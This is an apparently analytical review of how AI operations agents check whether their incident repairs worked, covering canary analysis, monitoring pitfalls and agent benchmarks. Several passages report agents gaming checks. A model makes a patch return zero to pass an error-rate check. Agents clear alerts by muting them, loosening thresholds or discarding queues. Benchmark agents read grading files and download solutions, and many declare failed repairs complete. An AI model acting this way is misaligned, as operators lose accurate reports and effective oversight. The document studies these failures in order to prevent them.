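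The team also withheld FUNNEL's results for some changes so that operators would judge those changes independently. After one faulty upgrade to Baidu's advertising system, FUNNEL found the problem in ten minutes, while the operators took an hour and a half, by which time customers had complained. Baidu still let its operators decide whether to roll back, partly because it had too few past cases of any particular combination to automate the decision.

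Netflix built a similar comparison into its release process. In April 2018, Google and Netflix released an open-source version called Kayenta (SiliconANGLE, 2018), which compares the canary servers with a baseline group that runs the old version. By default, it uses a Mann–Whitney U test for each metric (Spinnaker, *How canary judgment works*). The test pairs every reading from one group with every reading from the other and counts how often the canary's is higher. If the groups behave alike, this happens in about half of the pairs. Because the test uses only the order of the readings, one very large value can't dominate the result, and the readings don't need to follow a bell curve.

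Kayenta reports a metric as high or low only if the 98% confidence interval for the difference lies outside a tolerance band around zero. The band extends a quarter of the estimated difference on each side of zero. For an estimated rise of 40 ms, the whole interval has to lie above 10 ms, while for a rise of 4 ms it only has to lie above 1 ms. The band therefore screens out imprecise estimates but not small ones. Teams can set a minimum size separately, but the default ratio of 1.0 sets no minimum for increases. Noise can also hide a larger increase, as in one of Spinnaker's examples, where latency rises by 23% against a limit of 20% but the canary passes because the interval is too wide.

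Kayenta passes a metric when it finds no significant difference, which is sensible for a new release that should do no harm. To check a repair, the agent has to require a significant fall in errors on the repaired servers instead. Otherwise, if it applied a repair to half of the servers and they still failed as often as the others, Kayenta would give the repair a perfect score.

Both companies use this kind of comparison widely. Google Cloud's *Canary analysis* reports that Waze, the navigation company, estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents. This estimate is about the benefit of staged releases and doesn't measure how often Kayenta's verdicts are right.

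### Many changes at once

A control group helps less when other teams are changing the same servers. FUNNEL treats several changes to one server as a single change. Microsoft's Azure cloud had more than 300 rollouts a day, and about 45% of its server clusters received more than one a day. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the service that Azure built to find which of these rollouts, if any, had caused a fault.

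Gandalf uses the fact that each rollout reaches different servers at different times. For every rollout and type of fault, it counts the faults that occurred on a server after its update (P) and those that occurred in the 72 hours before (B). If P is larger than B, the score for that period is

log[(P − B + 1) / (B + 1)].

With 40 faults after the update and two before it, the score is log 13, or about 2.6. With 40 after and 38 before, it would be about −2.6, because the servers had nearly as many faults before the update. Gandalf adds the scores for four periods after the update, giving the first hour the most weight. It ignores a rollout if too many of the servers with the fault never received the update. Gandalf treats the rollout with the highest score as the suspected cause, and a separate step decides whether the damage is large enough to stop that rollout.

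Over eight months, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in the software that runs on customers' host servers, with a precision of 92.4%. For the services that manage the cloud, it raised 39 alarms, two of which were false, and missed two real problems. Li and colleagues report a recall, the share of real problems caught, of 99.8%. By the usual definition, recall would be about 95%, because Gandalf caught 37 of the 39 real problems. They seem to have divided the two misses by all 1,200 or so rollouts instead.

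One of Gandalf's errors shows the limit of judging by time. A faulty update deleted an important folder, but nothing failed until a customer's operating-system update later used the folder. Gandalf wrongly attributed the failure to the second update. People also misjudge causes. In another case, a team bypassed Gandalf's decision to stop their rollout because they believed from experience that their update hadn't caused the failures. Gandalf stopped the rollout again at the next stage, and the team then found the bug in their update.

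An agent can use the same principle by applying its repair to one server at a time. If each copy of the checkout service recovers just after its own change, an outside cause could explain the recoveries only if it followed the same schedule. If all ten recover together after the fourth change, either something outside has changed or the fourth change relieved a resource that they share. With 10% of requests failing, each copy has about five failures every ten seconds. If the agent can count failures that often and its setting takes effect at once, it could change one copy every ten seconds. About 225 more requests would fail than if it changed all the copies immediately.

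Later systems have extended this work. *Aegis* (Yan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) addressed changes in one Azure component that degrade another, sometimes in a different layer of the system. *A Multimodal Intelligent Change Assessment Framework for Microservice Systems* (2025) reports that its system has cut the time to respond to and resolve faulty changes by 90% over 11 months of use. That figure measures speed and doesn't show whether the responses were more accurate.

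### Background faults and false culprits

Large systems always contain some broken parts, so an agent that searches for a cause during an incident will nearly always find a candidate. Gaikwad and Pandey (2026) explain in *The Abstention Protocol* that between 0.3% and 1% of links in Azure's network show errors at any moment. A cluster with 10,000 links would have 30 to 100 faulty ones, and the network routes traffic around most of them without customers noticing. If an agent takes one of these links out of service just before an unrelated incident ends, the repair will seem to have ended the incident, and the explanation will be more convincing because the link really was faulty.

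Azure's earlier diagnostic system added up weighted evidence from many sources and blamed the component with the highest total. Background faults always added to the totals, so the system blamed a component even when the network had not caused the problem. Between 18% and 22% of its attributions were false, and adjusting the weights for one kind of fault made it worse at diagnosing others.

Its replacement, CoreSec, can abstain from naming a cause. Engineers classify each source of evidence as sufficient on its own, required for any decision, or only supporting other evidence. If required evidence is missing or the sources conflict, CoreSec abstains, blocks automatic repairs and passes the incident to an engineer with a list of what is missing. Over three years and more than 700,000 incidents, false attributions fell below 1%. CoreSec abstained in 10% of incidents at first and in 1.5% over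 the most recent six months, mainly because engineers added new sources of evidence.

Gaikwad and Pandey acknowledge an important weakness in these figures. They counted an attribution as correct if it matched the engineers' later report, but the engineers could see CoreSec's answer while writing that report. The old system's error rate also dates from before the deployment, so the two systems weren't compared on the same incidents. However, wrongly triggered repairs fell by about 80%, and that figure doesn't depend on the reports.

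An agent that has confirmed a recovery but can't explain it should report that the service has recovered and that the cause is unknown.

### Does the cause matter once the service is back?

During the incident, whether customers can pay matters more than why payments recovered, so the agent shouldn't prolong an outage to run a cleaner experiment. If the SLI has returned to normal and stays there, the agent can report that users are no longer affected, whatever caused the recovery.

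If the system recovered by itself, the agent's unnecessary change is still in place and may cause trouble later. Suppose the payment provider recovered while the agent was doubling each copy's pool size from 20 to 40. On a busy day the shop adds three more copies, and the 13 copies can then open 520 database connections, above the limit of 500. With the old pool size, the total would have been 260. The engineers who investigate the resulting outage may not think to look at an earlier incident that ended well.

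The original fault can also return. If the provider fails again next week, nobody will have asked it what went wrong or prepared a second provider, because everyone believed the larger pool had fixed the problem.

Finally, a false success in the agent's record of past repairs can mislead it in later incidents. If a type of fault clears by itself 60% of the time, a useless repair will appear to succeed about six times in ten. CoreSec had a documented problem of this kind, because some of its early evidence came from health reports that other teams had based partly on CoreSec's own earlier conclusions. Once it had blamed a switch, those reports counted as evidence against the same switch in the next incident, which sometimes hid unrelated failures for hours. The engineers removed the reports from the evidence.

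How much effort the agent should put into finding the cause therefore depends on what it will do with the answer. After a single restart that changes no settings, it can record the cause as unknown and watch for the problem to recur. Before it makes the larger pool permanent or applies it to other services, a reversal test on one copy is justified, even though the test causes about 30 failed requests a minute.

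## When does a healthy metric hide a failed repair?

An agent can be wrong about whether a repair worked if the metric measures the wrong thing, even when the agent has waited long enough, collected enough readings and established that its action caused the change. For example, the checkout service might report an accurate error rate of 0.1% while a tenth of customers can't reach it. More readings won't correct this mistake, so the agent needs a different measurement.

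### Missing data

Suppose the larger connection pool makes all ten copies of the checkout service crash. They then report no metrics, including failure counts, so what the agent sees depends on how its monitoring software treats missing data.

Prometheus doesn't fire an alert when a query returns no data, according to documentation from Grafana, which makes graphing and alerting software. Robust Perception, a consultancy that specialises in Prometheus, gives the example of a rule that fires when fewer than half of a program's copies are reachable. If every copy disappears from the list of programs to monitor, the rule has no data to average, so it doesn't fire.

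Grafana can report that an alert has resolved because its data disappeared. If an alert is firing for one region and that region's readings stop while other regions continue to report, Grafana leaves the alert firing for two more evaluation intervals, then sets it to normal and sends a message that it has resolved. This default avoids needless alerts in cloud systems, where servers are often added and removed. Grafana attaches the reason "MissingSeries" to such an alert, and an agent should check for it before counting the alert as resolved.

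CloudWatch, the monitoring service of Amazon's cloud platform, lets its users choose. AWS's *Configuring how CloudWatch alarms treat missing data* lists what happens to an alarm when all its recent readings are missing:

| Setting | State of the alarm |
|---|---|
| Missing (the default) | Insufficient data |
| Not breaching | OK |
| Breaching | Alarm |
| Ignore | Unchanged |

For an alarm that triggers a rollback, AWS suggests treating missing data as "breaching" if the metric normally reports all the time. It suggests "not breaching" for a metric that produces readings only when an error occurs, because missing data is then normal. But if a single query covers several servers and one of them stops reporting, CloudWatch treats that server as OK whichever setting the user has chosen.

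After a checkout service restarts, a missing error count can mean either that it has had no failures or that it is down. PromLabs' *Dealing with Missing Time Series in Prometheus* (2023) explains that a count broken down by type, such as failed payments by provider, doesn't exist until the first event of that type. Grafana shows how to make a query return zero when it finds no data, for cases where gaps are harmless. If an agent used that query to check a restart, a crashed service would appear to have an error rate of zero.

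To avoid these traps, the agent should require evidence of activity before it trusts a low error count. For the checkout service, it could require that all ten copies are reporting and together complete at least 2,000 checkouts a minute. It should count the copies instead of matching their names, because Kubernetes gives replacement pods new names.

### Requests that never arrive

An error rate can also fall because the failing requests no longer reach the service. For example, if a tenth of customers pay through a provider that has stopped answering, and the agent blocks their requests at the edge of the network, the service's error rate falls but those customers still can't pay.

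| Per minute | Normal | During the incident | After the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that reach the service | 3,000 | 3,000 | 2,700 |
| Failed requests | 3 | 300 | 3 |
| Error rate | 0.1% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Successful checkouts | 2,997 | 2,700 | 2,697 |

The error rate is back to normal, but as many customers as before still cannot pay. Goodput, the last row, shows that the problem remains. The agent should compare goodput with its usual level for that hour, since traffic also falls for ordinary reasons. Google generally avoids monitoring systems that try to learn thresholds, but makes an exception for simple rules that detect unexpected changes in the rate of user requests.

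Some alerts clear when traffic falls, even if the same percentage of requests still fails. An example alert in Google's *Practical Alerting* fires only when more than 1% of requests fail and there is more than one error a second. The example service receives four requests a second and 15% of them fail, which is 0.6 errors a second, so the alert does not fire. If the service received ten requests a second and 15% still failed, the alert would fire, and a drop to six requests a second would clear it without any repair.

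Measures of total harm have the same weakness. Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SRE-Marathon*, a benchmark in which agents run an application while new faults keep arriving, define service degradation as

D = ∫ min{1, e(t) + ℓ(t)} q(t) dt

where e is the share of requests that fail, ℓ the share that take longer than 2.5 seconds, and q the rate of requests at the application's entry point. Weighting by traffic makes sense, because a fault does more harm at a busy hour. But a request that never reaches the entry point adds nothing to D, so an agent that blocked half of the traffic could halve D without repairing anything. The benchmark scores repairs separately, and blocking traffic wouldn't by itself earn that score.

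Synthetic requests, which a test program sends from outside as if it were a customer, fill part of this gap. Google's program for this, Prober, can check the content of a response as well as whether one arrived. Engineers can send requests both to the public address and directly to the servers behind it to tell whether a fault lies in the servers or on the way to them.

A synthetic request tests only the path it follows. During the incident in the table, a test purchase through a working payment provider will succeed every time. Even if the test program picks providers at random in proportion to real use, when 10% of payments fail there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that ten test purchases will all succeed. The agent therefore also needs to check goodput.

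### Averages and percentiles

A typical request can become much faster while the slowest ones hardly change, as a demonstration in MetalBear's *Auto-Verifying Your AI-SRE’s Fixes (Part II)* shows. MetalBear planted the bugs itself and sells mirrord, the tool it demonstrates. Mirrord runs altered code against a real cluster without deploying it, so the check took place before the change went live.

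The test system had a checkout program that requested each item's price from a pricing program. One pricing call in ten took about 1.5 seconds, and checkout had no time limit for these calls. An alert fired because 99th-percentile latency was above 300 ms. HolmesGPT, an open-source agent that investigates alerts, suggested four remedies, including a cache of recent prices. A Claude model wrote the cache, and MetalBear's checker sent 100 requests to each version.

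| Latency | Without the cache | With the cache | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 529.8 ms | 0.9 ms | None |
| 99th percentile | 2,162 ms | 2,010 ms | 300 ms |

The median fell by 99.8% because the cache answered most requests immediately, but the slowest requests still had to wait for the pricing program. The checker rejected the change because it used the alert's own limit, while one that checked the median would have reported success. With only 100 requests in each run, the small improvement from 2,162 to 2,010 ms may be due to chance.

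MetalBear then wrote a different patch by hand, which stopped waiting for slow pricing calls after a short time. It reports that this patch passed with a 99th percentile latency of about 330 ms, but doesn't explain how it passed when the limit was 300 ms. Without a patch, half of the requests had taken more than about 530 ms, so under the same conditions the patch's time limit must have cut short at least half of them. MetalBear gives no error rate for this run. If those requests ended in errors, the patch improved latency by returning errors sooner. Google recommends tracking the latency of failed requests separately because errors can return very quickly.

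The error rate can mislead in a similar way. In MetalBear's other test, checkout failed for one kind of item, which made up 10% of requests. The Claude model changed the program to return zero for that item instead of an error. The error rate fell to 0% and the checker passed the patch. MetalBear doesn't say what the zero stands for, but if it is the price, customers now get the item for free. A test purchase that compared the amount charged with the correct price would have caught this.

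An average can also hide slow requests. In Google's example, a service has an average latency of 100 ms, but 1% of its requests take five seconds. Those requests add only 50 ms to the average. If a web page needs ten calls to such a service, about 10% of page views will include at least one five-second wait.

A metric that combines all customers can also hide a group for which nothing has improved. Suppose 9.5% of all checkouts fail at one payment provider and 0.5% fail at another, and the repair fixes only the first provider. The overall error rate falls to about 0.6%, below the shop's limit of 1%, but every customer of the second provider still fails to pay. The agent should apply its limit separately to each group that the incident affected. To reduce false alarms, it should use the diagnosis to choose these groups instead of testing every possible grouping.

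### Status indicators and unfinished repairs

A status indicator reduces many facts to a word or a colour, so an agent that stops when it turns green can miss faults that the indicator doesn't cover. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents leave undone after an apparent repair. Its 12 tasks include restoring power to a server, recovering a damaged database and repairing a storage cluster. Each of 18 combinations of agent software and model attempted every task three times. Each attempt began on a freshly built system and typically lasted up to 30 minutes. Hidden scripts then inspected the system.

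| Kind of check | What it tests | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The service works and its data are consistent | 1,276 of 1,395 (91.5%) |
| Durability | The repair survives a restart or a reapplied configuration | 131 of 162 (80.9%) |
| Cleanup | No incident record, leftover package or outdated setting remains | 189 of 486 (38.9%) |

The percentages come from different mixes of tasks, so they don't show how the same repairs fared across the three stages. The cleanup figure is based on only two tasks. Average scores ranged from 45.5% to 89.2%, and the best combination, Claude Code with the Fable 5 model, completed 77.8% of its attempts perfectly.

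In one task, a storage cluster was slow to recover. Agents could repair the settings that the usual status commands display but leave in the configuration database a limit on one device's recovery speed, which those commands don't show. Problems with hidden settings like this affected 15 of the 18 combinations in at least one attempt. To find them, an agent has to compare the complete configuration with a known good copy.

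Gao and colleagues based another task on a real incident at a university computing centre that used Pelican, a platform for sharing research data between institutions. Engineers had rebuilt a server, which gave it a new cryptographic identity. The central registry still held the old one, so clients could no longer fetch data. A complete repair had to make the registry trust the new identity, restore the services that depended on it and close the incident record.

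Agents failed in three ways. Some stopped when the registry listed the server as "approved", without comparing the cryptographic keys behind that status. Others corrected the keys but made a neighbouring server unreachable, so clients still couldn't fetch data. The strongest attempts passed 14 of the 15 checks but left the incident marked as open, and only one attempt in 54 closed it.

Fetching a file as an ordinary client would have exposed the first two failures, because it depends on both the keys and the neighbouring server. It wouldn't have exposed the open incident record, since data flowed normally in those attempts. An open record does less harm than an outage, but it can lead engineers to investigate a fault that no longer exists, or another program to hold back traffic. The near-universal failure to close the record may be due as much to the task as to the agents. Gao and colleagues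 kept the grading criteria hidden, and clearly asking the agents to close the record might have produced a much better result.

Checking can itself cause damage. In the database task, the data needed for recovery were in a log file beside the database. Opening the database could make the software clean up that log and discard the data. Thirteen of the 18 combinations ran this kind of destructive check in at least one attempt. An agent should copy damaged data before inspecting it, and work on the copy.

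### Tools that return wrong answers

Even a well-chosen metric can still mislead if the tool that reads it is faulty. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that tests whether a server is reachable. The tool sends a message to the server's network address, which it looks up in a fixed list. If the network later assigns that address to another machine, that machine replies and the tool reports that the server is healthy. The tool raises no error, so the agent has no reason to doubt the result.

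RIVA divides the work between two agents. One chooses a fact to verify and interprets the evidence. The other finds a way to test that fact, runs the test and records the result in a shared history. The first agent may draw a conclusion only after K different tests of the same fact. With K = 2, for example, the second agent might read a program's logs through the usual tool and then open the log files directly on the server.

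The experiment compared RIVA with a standard single agent on diagnosis tasks from AIOpsLab, a benchmark for cloud operations. It used the open model gpt-oss-120b. In some runs, the researchers made either the log tool or the metrics tool return an empty result.

| Method | All tools correct | Faulty log tool | Faulty metrics tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | 28.0% | 25.9% | 28.6% |
| RIVA, one test per fact | 27.7% | 24.8% | 29.0% |
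| RIVA, two tests per fact | 43.8% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| RIVA, three tests per fact | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With a faulty tool, two tests per fact raised the average success rate from 27.3% to 50.0%. This is weaker evidence of protection against faulty tools than it seems, because the faults barely affected the standard agent's average. RIVA also did better with faulty tools than with correct ones, which suggests the results are noisy. Abuzakuk and colleagues credit most of the improvement with correct tools to splitting the work between two agents. But RIVA with one test per fact splits the work the same way and showed no improvement, so the second test seems to matter more.

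The agents failed with three tests because AIOpsLab didn't offer three different ways to test most facts, and they searched until they ran out of steps. A checker that requires three tests needs a way to stop and return "inconclusive". The tasks also involved finding faults rather than confirming repairs, and an agent can notice an empty result more easily than a plausible wrong number.

Two tests protect the agent only if they can fail separately. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) gives the formula for a group of independent checks, in a model of agents that earn rewards for claimed successes. If check k detects a false claim with probability s_k, *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) puts the probability that all K checks miss it at

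(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − s_K).

Three checks that each catch 70% of false successes would together miss only 2.7% if they failed independently. But if all three read the same metrics database, and in 10% of cases its data are wrong in a way that makes all three miss the failure, they would together miss about 12% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.027). Adding more checks on that database could not reduce this below 10%. A better additional check would use another source, such as the payment provider's record of completed payments.

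Attackers, or an agent with enough access, can also manipulate telemetry, so a checker should give the most weight to sources that neither can alter.

### When clearing the alert becomes the goal

A metric that works well for observing a service may stop working once an agent is rewarded for improving that metric, an effect known as Goodhart's law. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts Goodhart's observation that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to break down once policymakers used them for control. Strathern later generalized this to say that a measure is no longer a good one once it becomes a target.

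Operations agents often have such a target. *Incident-Arena* notes that another benchmark, ITBench, counts an incident as mitigated when its alert clears, and Kubernaut's outcome rule on live systems is even more lenient. Normally an alert clears because someone has fixed the fault. An agent that searches for any action that clears it will also find these:

| Action | Why the signal looks healthy | What remains wrong | Check that exposes it |
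|---|---|---|---|
| Mute the checkout alert | Nobody receives a message | 10% of checkouts fail | Read the error rate directly |
| Raise the limit from 1% to 15% | The error rate is now below the limit | 10% of checkouts fail | Compare the alert rule with its earlier version |
| Discard the queue of the image-resizing service | New jobs no longer have to wait | 60,000 jobs are lost | Compare jobs accepted with jobs completed |

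An agent can hide a failed repair without intending to deceive anyone. Suppose it records which actions cleared an alert and how quickly. Discarding the queue clears the alert every time and takes seconds, while adding servers clears it 80% of the time and takes five minutes. An agent that chooses the action with the best record will learn to discard queues.

Each of these actions can be justified. An overloaded service may have to discard work to recover, and thresholds sometimes need to change. Google describes how the team that ran Bigtable, one of its databases, once received so many alerts that it missed the few that mattered to users. The team temporarily relaxed its latency target and turned off email alerts while it fixed the underlying problems. The people responsible for the target made that decision openly and didn't count the drop in alerts as a repair. An agent can propose the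 same kind of change, but it should report the change as a change to the target and leave the incident open.

### Protecting the check

Fixing the criteria before the action prevents an agent from relaxing a limit or picking a flattering metric afterwards, but it doesn't correct a poor criterion. MetalBear's error-rate limit was in place before the test, and the checker still passed a patch that returned zero for an item. Criteria can also miss a fault that stays below every threshold. *SRE-Marathon* has 44 alert rules, but when a fault has produced no observed symptom, Tian and colleagues verify that the agent has corrected the code or setting responsible.

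A team can also run the checker as a separate program, with alert rules, thresholds and stored metrics that the agent can read but not change. This prevents the agent from muting the alert or editing its threshold. However, the agent can still lower latency by discarding the queue, and the checker will correctly measure the drop. Separation also doesn't help if the checker relies on the same mistaken assumption as the agent, which is likely when the same language model does both jobs with the same data.

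Keeping the criteria secret is hard because agents sometimes look for them. A review of the agents' commands in InfraBench flagged 27 of 16,511 as risky, and 22 of those were attempts to examine the grading system. Most listed directories or gathered test files. One agent ran the grading script and read the files that held its score, and another twice downloaded the published solution. Gao and colleagues left these attempts in their results and disclosed the behaviour. The review didn't cover every attempt, so the true number may be higher. On a live system, the agent has to know the main goal, but a team can keep a few extra checks where the agent has no access.

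Guardrail metrics make it harder to improve one number by damaging another. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that when a target leaves out something people care about, optimisation can sacrifice any amount of it for a tiny gain in the target. Each guardrail covers one of the missing things, but some are always left out. For example, goodput wouldn't reveal the discarded queue in the table, because the image service returns to its normal 1,000 completed jobs a second after losing 60,000 jobs. Only comparing the number of jobs accepted with the number completed shows the loss.

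Instructions to agents help less on complex work. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) reports results from ImpossibleBench, which gives coding agents tests that they can pass only by cheating. Telling GPT-5 to stop and report the conflict reduced cheating from 92% to 1% on simple tasks, but only from 66% to 54% on tasks in larger code repositories. Letting the model ask a person to intervene reduced cheating on the larger-repository tasks to 9%. In Gomez's separate study of eight models, a way to report problems reduced cheating from 23.6% to 15.0%, a written policy reduced it to 9.7%, and the two together eliminated it in six of the models. GPT-5 dates from 2025 and these were coding tasks, so the rates may not carry over to current agents on live systems. The results suggest, though, that an agent is less likely to mute an alert about a problem it can't fix if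 it can hand the incident to an engineer.

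## How well do current agents judge whether their repairs worked?

Researchers usually test how well agents judge their repairs by breaking a system on purpose. An agent repairs the system and says when it has finished, and a program that the agent can't influence then tests whether the repair worked. If that test is too easy, it passes failed repairs and makes agents look more reliable than they are.

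### What counts as a successful repair

Abuzakuk and colleagues ran their experiment with faulty tools on the benchmark AIOpsLab. It counts a repair as successful if every service is up afterwards, according to *Incident-Arena*. Only 13 of the 86 AIOpsLab tasks listed in *AOI* (2026), a paper on learning from agents' failed attempts, require a repair. The others involve detecting, locating or explaining a fault.

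*ITBench* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2025) defines success as clearing the alerts that started the incident. An attempt ends when the agent chooses to stop, so the score depends partly on whether the agent can tell that it has finished. Agents resolved 13.8% of the incident scenarios in the first edition and 11.4% in the later, larger edition. Both figures date from 2025 and are weak evidence of how current models perform.

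Clearing an alert can be much easier than fixing the fault behind it. Clark and colleagues report that in eight of ITBench's 18 repair problems, a loop that restarts pods can clear the alert without fixing the defect. In their own benchmark, SREGym, a repair passes only if the fault is gone and the system is healthy again. *Incident-Arena* adds a period of observation under load and a durability check. The last column of the table gives examples of failed repairs that could still pass each test.

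| Benchmark | A repair passes if | Failed repair that could pass |
|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab | Every service is up | All copies run, but payments fail |
| ITBench | The alerts have cleared | A restart hides the fault for a while |
| SREGym | The fault has gone and the system is healthy | The next restart brings the old setting back |
| *Incident-Arena* | Metrics stay within limits for 180 seconds under load, the repair survives a restart or the trigger, and the agent changed nothing off limits | A slow memory leak returns after seven hours |

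### Results on SREGym

SREGym has 90 problems, which range from a wrong port number to a failing disk. The agent first submits a diagnosis, which a language model grades against the known cause by answering nine yes-or-no questions. This grader agreed with a human expert on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses. The agent then makes a second submission to declare the repair finished, and a program checks whether the fault is gone, what share of user requests succeed, and the state of the application and the cluster.

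Clark and colleagues tested four combinations of agent and model. Two of the agents, Claude Code and Codex, are general coding agents. Chen, Pan and colleagues (*STRATUS*, 2025) built a third, Stratus, specifically for cloud operations. It divides the work among several specialised agents. Each combination attempted every problem three times without noise and three times with it, where noise means brief disturbances elsewhere that cleared by themselves. Each attempt could last up to 30 minutes.

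| Agent and model | Repaired, quiet | Repaired, noisy | Diagnosed and repaired, quiet | Diagnosed and repaired, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 61.1% | 54.8% | 39.6% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.6% | 76.3% | 60.7% | 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 63.7% | 61.9% | 53.3% | 45.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 41.9% | 27.4% | 26.7% |

In the quiet system, 21% to 60% of attempts ended without a working repair. This is an upper limit on the rate of false success, because the scores don't separate agents that ran out of time from agents that wrongly believed they had finished.

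The gap between the repair columns and the last two columns comes from successful repairs that followed a wrong diagnosis. In the quiet system, these repairs made up 16% to 32% of successful repairs. Some agents applied a standard remedy that happened to suit the symptom. Others noticed that the failure persisted and tried something else, so agents can sometimes recognise that a repair has failed. Stratus with Sonnet made an average of 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. With noise, the average after a wrong diagnosis fell to 1.6, perhaps partly because Stratus often ran out of time in the noisy system.

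Claude Code and Codex rarely queried the stored metrics, logs and traces. Such queries made up only 2% to 3% of their tool calls, compared with 15% to 17% for Stratus, which has built-in tools for this. Most of the coding agents' calls listed the state of pods and other components or read their logs directly. Another 7% to 9% tested network connections, for example by sending a request to a service. These figures cover the whole attempt, including the diagnosis, but they suggest that both agents judged their repairs more by component status than by metrics.

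All the agents also tended to accept the first plausible cause they found. In one problem, a database had the wrong password, so a program that depended on it crashed. Agents often blamed the program's low memory limit instead. In one run, the agent mentioned the password command several times as a possible cause but still blamed the memory limit. Clark and colleagues observed that after agents wrote down a cause, they read later evidence as support for it. An agent with this habit could misread the metrics after a repair in the same way.

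Thirteen of the problems involve kinds of failure that earlier benchmarks lacked, such as disk errors and metastable failures. Claude Code both diagnosed and repaired the fault in 28% of quiet runs on these problems, compared with 61% on problems taken from AIOpsLab and ITBench. Its repair rate hardly changed, at 74% and 72%, but it diagnosed the unfamiliar failures much less often. Codex and Stratus repaired fewer of the unfamiliar failures. With only 13 problems, these comparisons are rough.

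### Results on Incident-Arena

*Incident-Arena* gives more detail on how agents go wrong after they have found the right repair. Its 20 tasks run on an online shop, a business management system and a chat service modelled on Slack. Ten models attempted every task three times at each of their reasoning settings, for a total of 3,000 trials. In each trial, the agent had an hour and could read metrics and logs but not alter them.

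When the agent declared it was finished or reached its one-hour limit, the benchmark shut the agent down and measured the service for 180 seconds while simulated users kept sending requests. The measurement began at a fixed point in the traffic cycle, so the agent couldn't choose a quiet moment. For every task, a scripted reference fix passed the test and an agent that did nothing failed it, though the results include only one run of each.

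Averaged over its reasoning settings, GPT-6 Astra passed 59% of trials, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54% and the weakest model, Muse Spark 1.3, passed 26%. With only 20 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-6 Astra runs from 43% to 74%. Its results also varied between attempts at the same task, and its chance of passing a typical task three times in a row was about 41%.

Some of the preprint's numbers are inconsistent. It gives the best score of any model at a single setting as 64.3% in the summary, 65% in the conclusion and 60% in a chart. It classifies 1,948 failures, but the models' pass rates imply about 1,861. The differences are too small to change the main pattern, but the exact figures are provisional.

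Agents declared completion in 2,675 trials, and on either failure total, about 60% of those repairs did not pass. The pass rate of about 40% is far below the 91% certainty at which closing the checkout incident became the better choice. However, the failure rate overstates how badly agents misjudge routine repairs. The tasks target known weaknesses of leading models, and some repairs failed only because the agent had changed something it wasn't allowed to change. An agent may also have declared completion without being sure, since that was the way to end the trial early.

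### Right repair, failed trial

The agents found the first correct action quickly, after a median of 3.3 minutes, and usually applied the rest of the fix soon afterwards. In the 2,967 trials with a usable record of actions, the results were:

| What the agent applied | Trials | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole reference fix | 1,638 | 966 (59%) |
| Part of it or none | 1,329 | 73 (5.5%) |

Partial fixes are the clearest evidence of how often agents misjudge their repairs. On the twelve tasks with more than one fault, agents applied only part of the fix in 595 trials and declared the repair complete in 549 of them. Only 15 of the partial fixes passed, so in at least 534 of the 595 trials (90%), the agent declared a failed repair complete. The agents probably saw one symptom disappear after the first repair and concluded that they had solved the whole problem.

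Of the 672 trials that failed even though the agent had applied the whole fix, 340 failed only because the service's metrics were outside their limits. In some of these, the fix needed more time, for example because a queue was still draining or a restart was still under way. More often, the fault had left damage, such as a backlog or duplicate records, and most of these services did not recover during the graded period. The agent needed to see from the metrics that work remained and then clear up the damage, because waiting longer would not have been enough.

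The scripted fix used the same actions and passed, so the difference must come from timing, from what else the agent did, or from chance. The script may have acted sooner, before much damage had built up. An agent that follows a correct procedure late may have to add steps to it.

Another 329 of the 672 trials failed a safety check. (The two groups add up to 669, and the preprint doesn't account for the other three.) Many of these agents spoiled a repair they had already made. In 145 trials, the agent moved a maintenance job to a time that was still unsafe. In 38, it raised a connection pool above its permitted maximum after setting it correctly. As in the checkout example, the service's metrics may not show that a pool is too large.

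### Declared too early, or didn't last

Two kinds of misjudgment stand out among the failures. In 756 trials, the agent said it had finished while the service was still outside its limits. In 782, the change was in place when the agent said this, but it did not survive a restart or the next occurrence of the trigger. Some trials belong to both groups, so the two numbers can't be added.

Agents could in principle have avoided the 756 early declarations by measuring the service under load, because the readings were bad at the time. In 376 of these cases, early declaration was the main defect, since the agent had changed nothing it shouldn't have and its changes all lasted. But the benchmark's limits weren't disclosed to the agents, so an agent that saw slightly slow responses had to guess whether they were acceptable. On a live system with a stated SLO, an agent could compare its readings with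 the target and might do better.

Better readings wouldn't have exposed the 782 repairs that did not last, because a temporary setting works as well as a permanent one until something reverts it. To catch such a repair, an agent has to restart the program, wait for the event that would revert the setting, or check that it changed the stored configuration as well as the running one.

### Does waiting make repairs worse?

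Agents that took longer to declare after their last correct action passed less often. The table covers trials in which the agent applied the whole reference fix and the benchmark recorded the behaviour in question.

| Behaviour after the fix | Trials | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Declared within 2 minutes | 441 | 72% |
| Declared after 2 to 10 minutes | 782 | 60% |
| Declared after 10 minutes or more | 143 | 19% |
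| Made no further change | 638 | 70% |
| Made a further change | 931 | 53% |
| Fewer than 5 read-only checks | 518 | 63% |
| 5 to 8 read-only checks | 444 | 66% |
| 9 or more read-only checks | 607 | 52% |

The table shows only a correlation, which could arise even if waiting always helped, so it doesn't contradict the use of stabilization windows. It is also consistent with the 756 early declarations, which counted as "too early" because the metrics were still bad, however many minutes had passed.

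Suppose 100 agents apply the same correct fix. In 70 cases the service recovers within a minute, and in the other 30 the fault has left damage behind. Each agent watches the metrics and stops when they look healthy or when it gives up. The first 70 stop early and pass. The other 30 work for ten more minutes, and half of them pass. The pass rate is then 100% for the early group and 50% for the late group, even though the extra time let 15 more agents pass.

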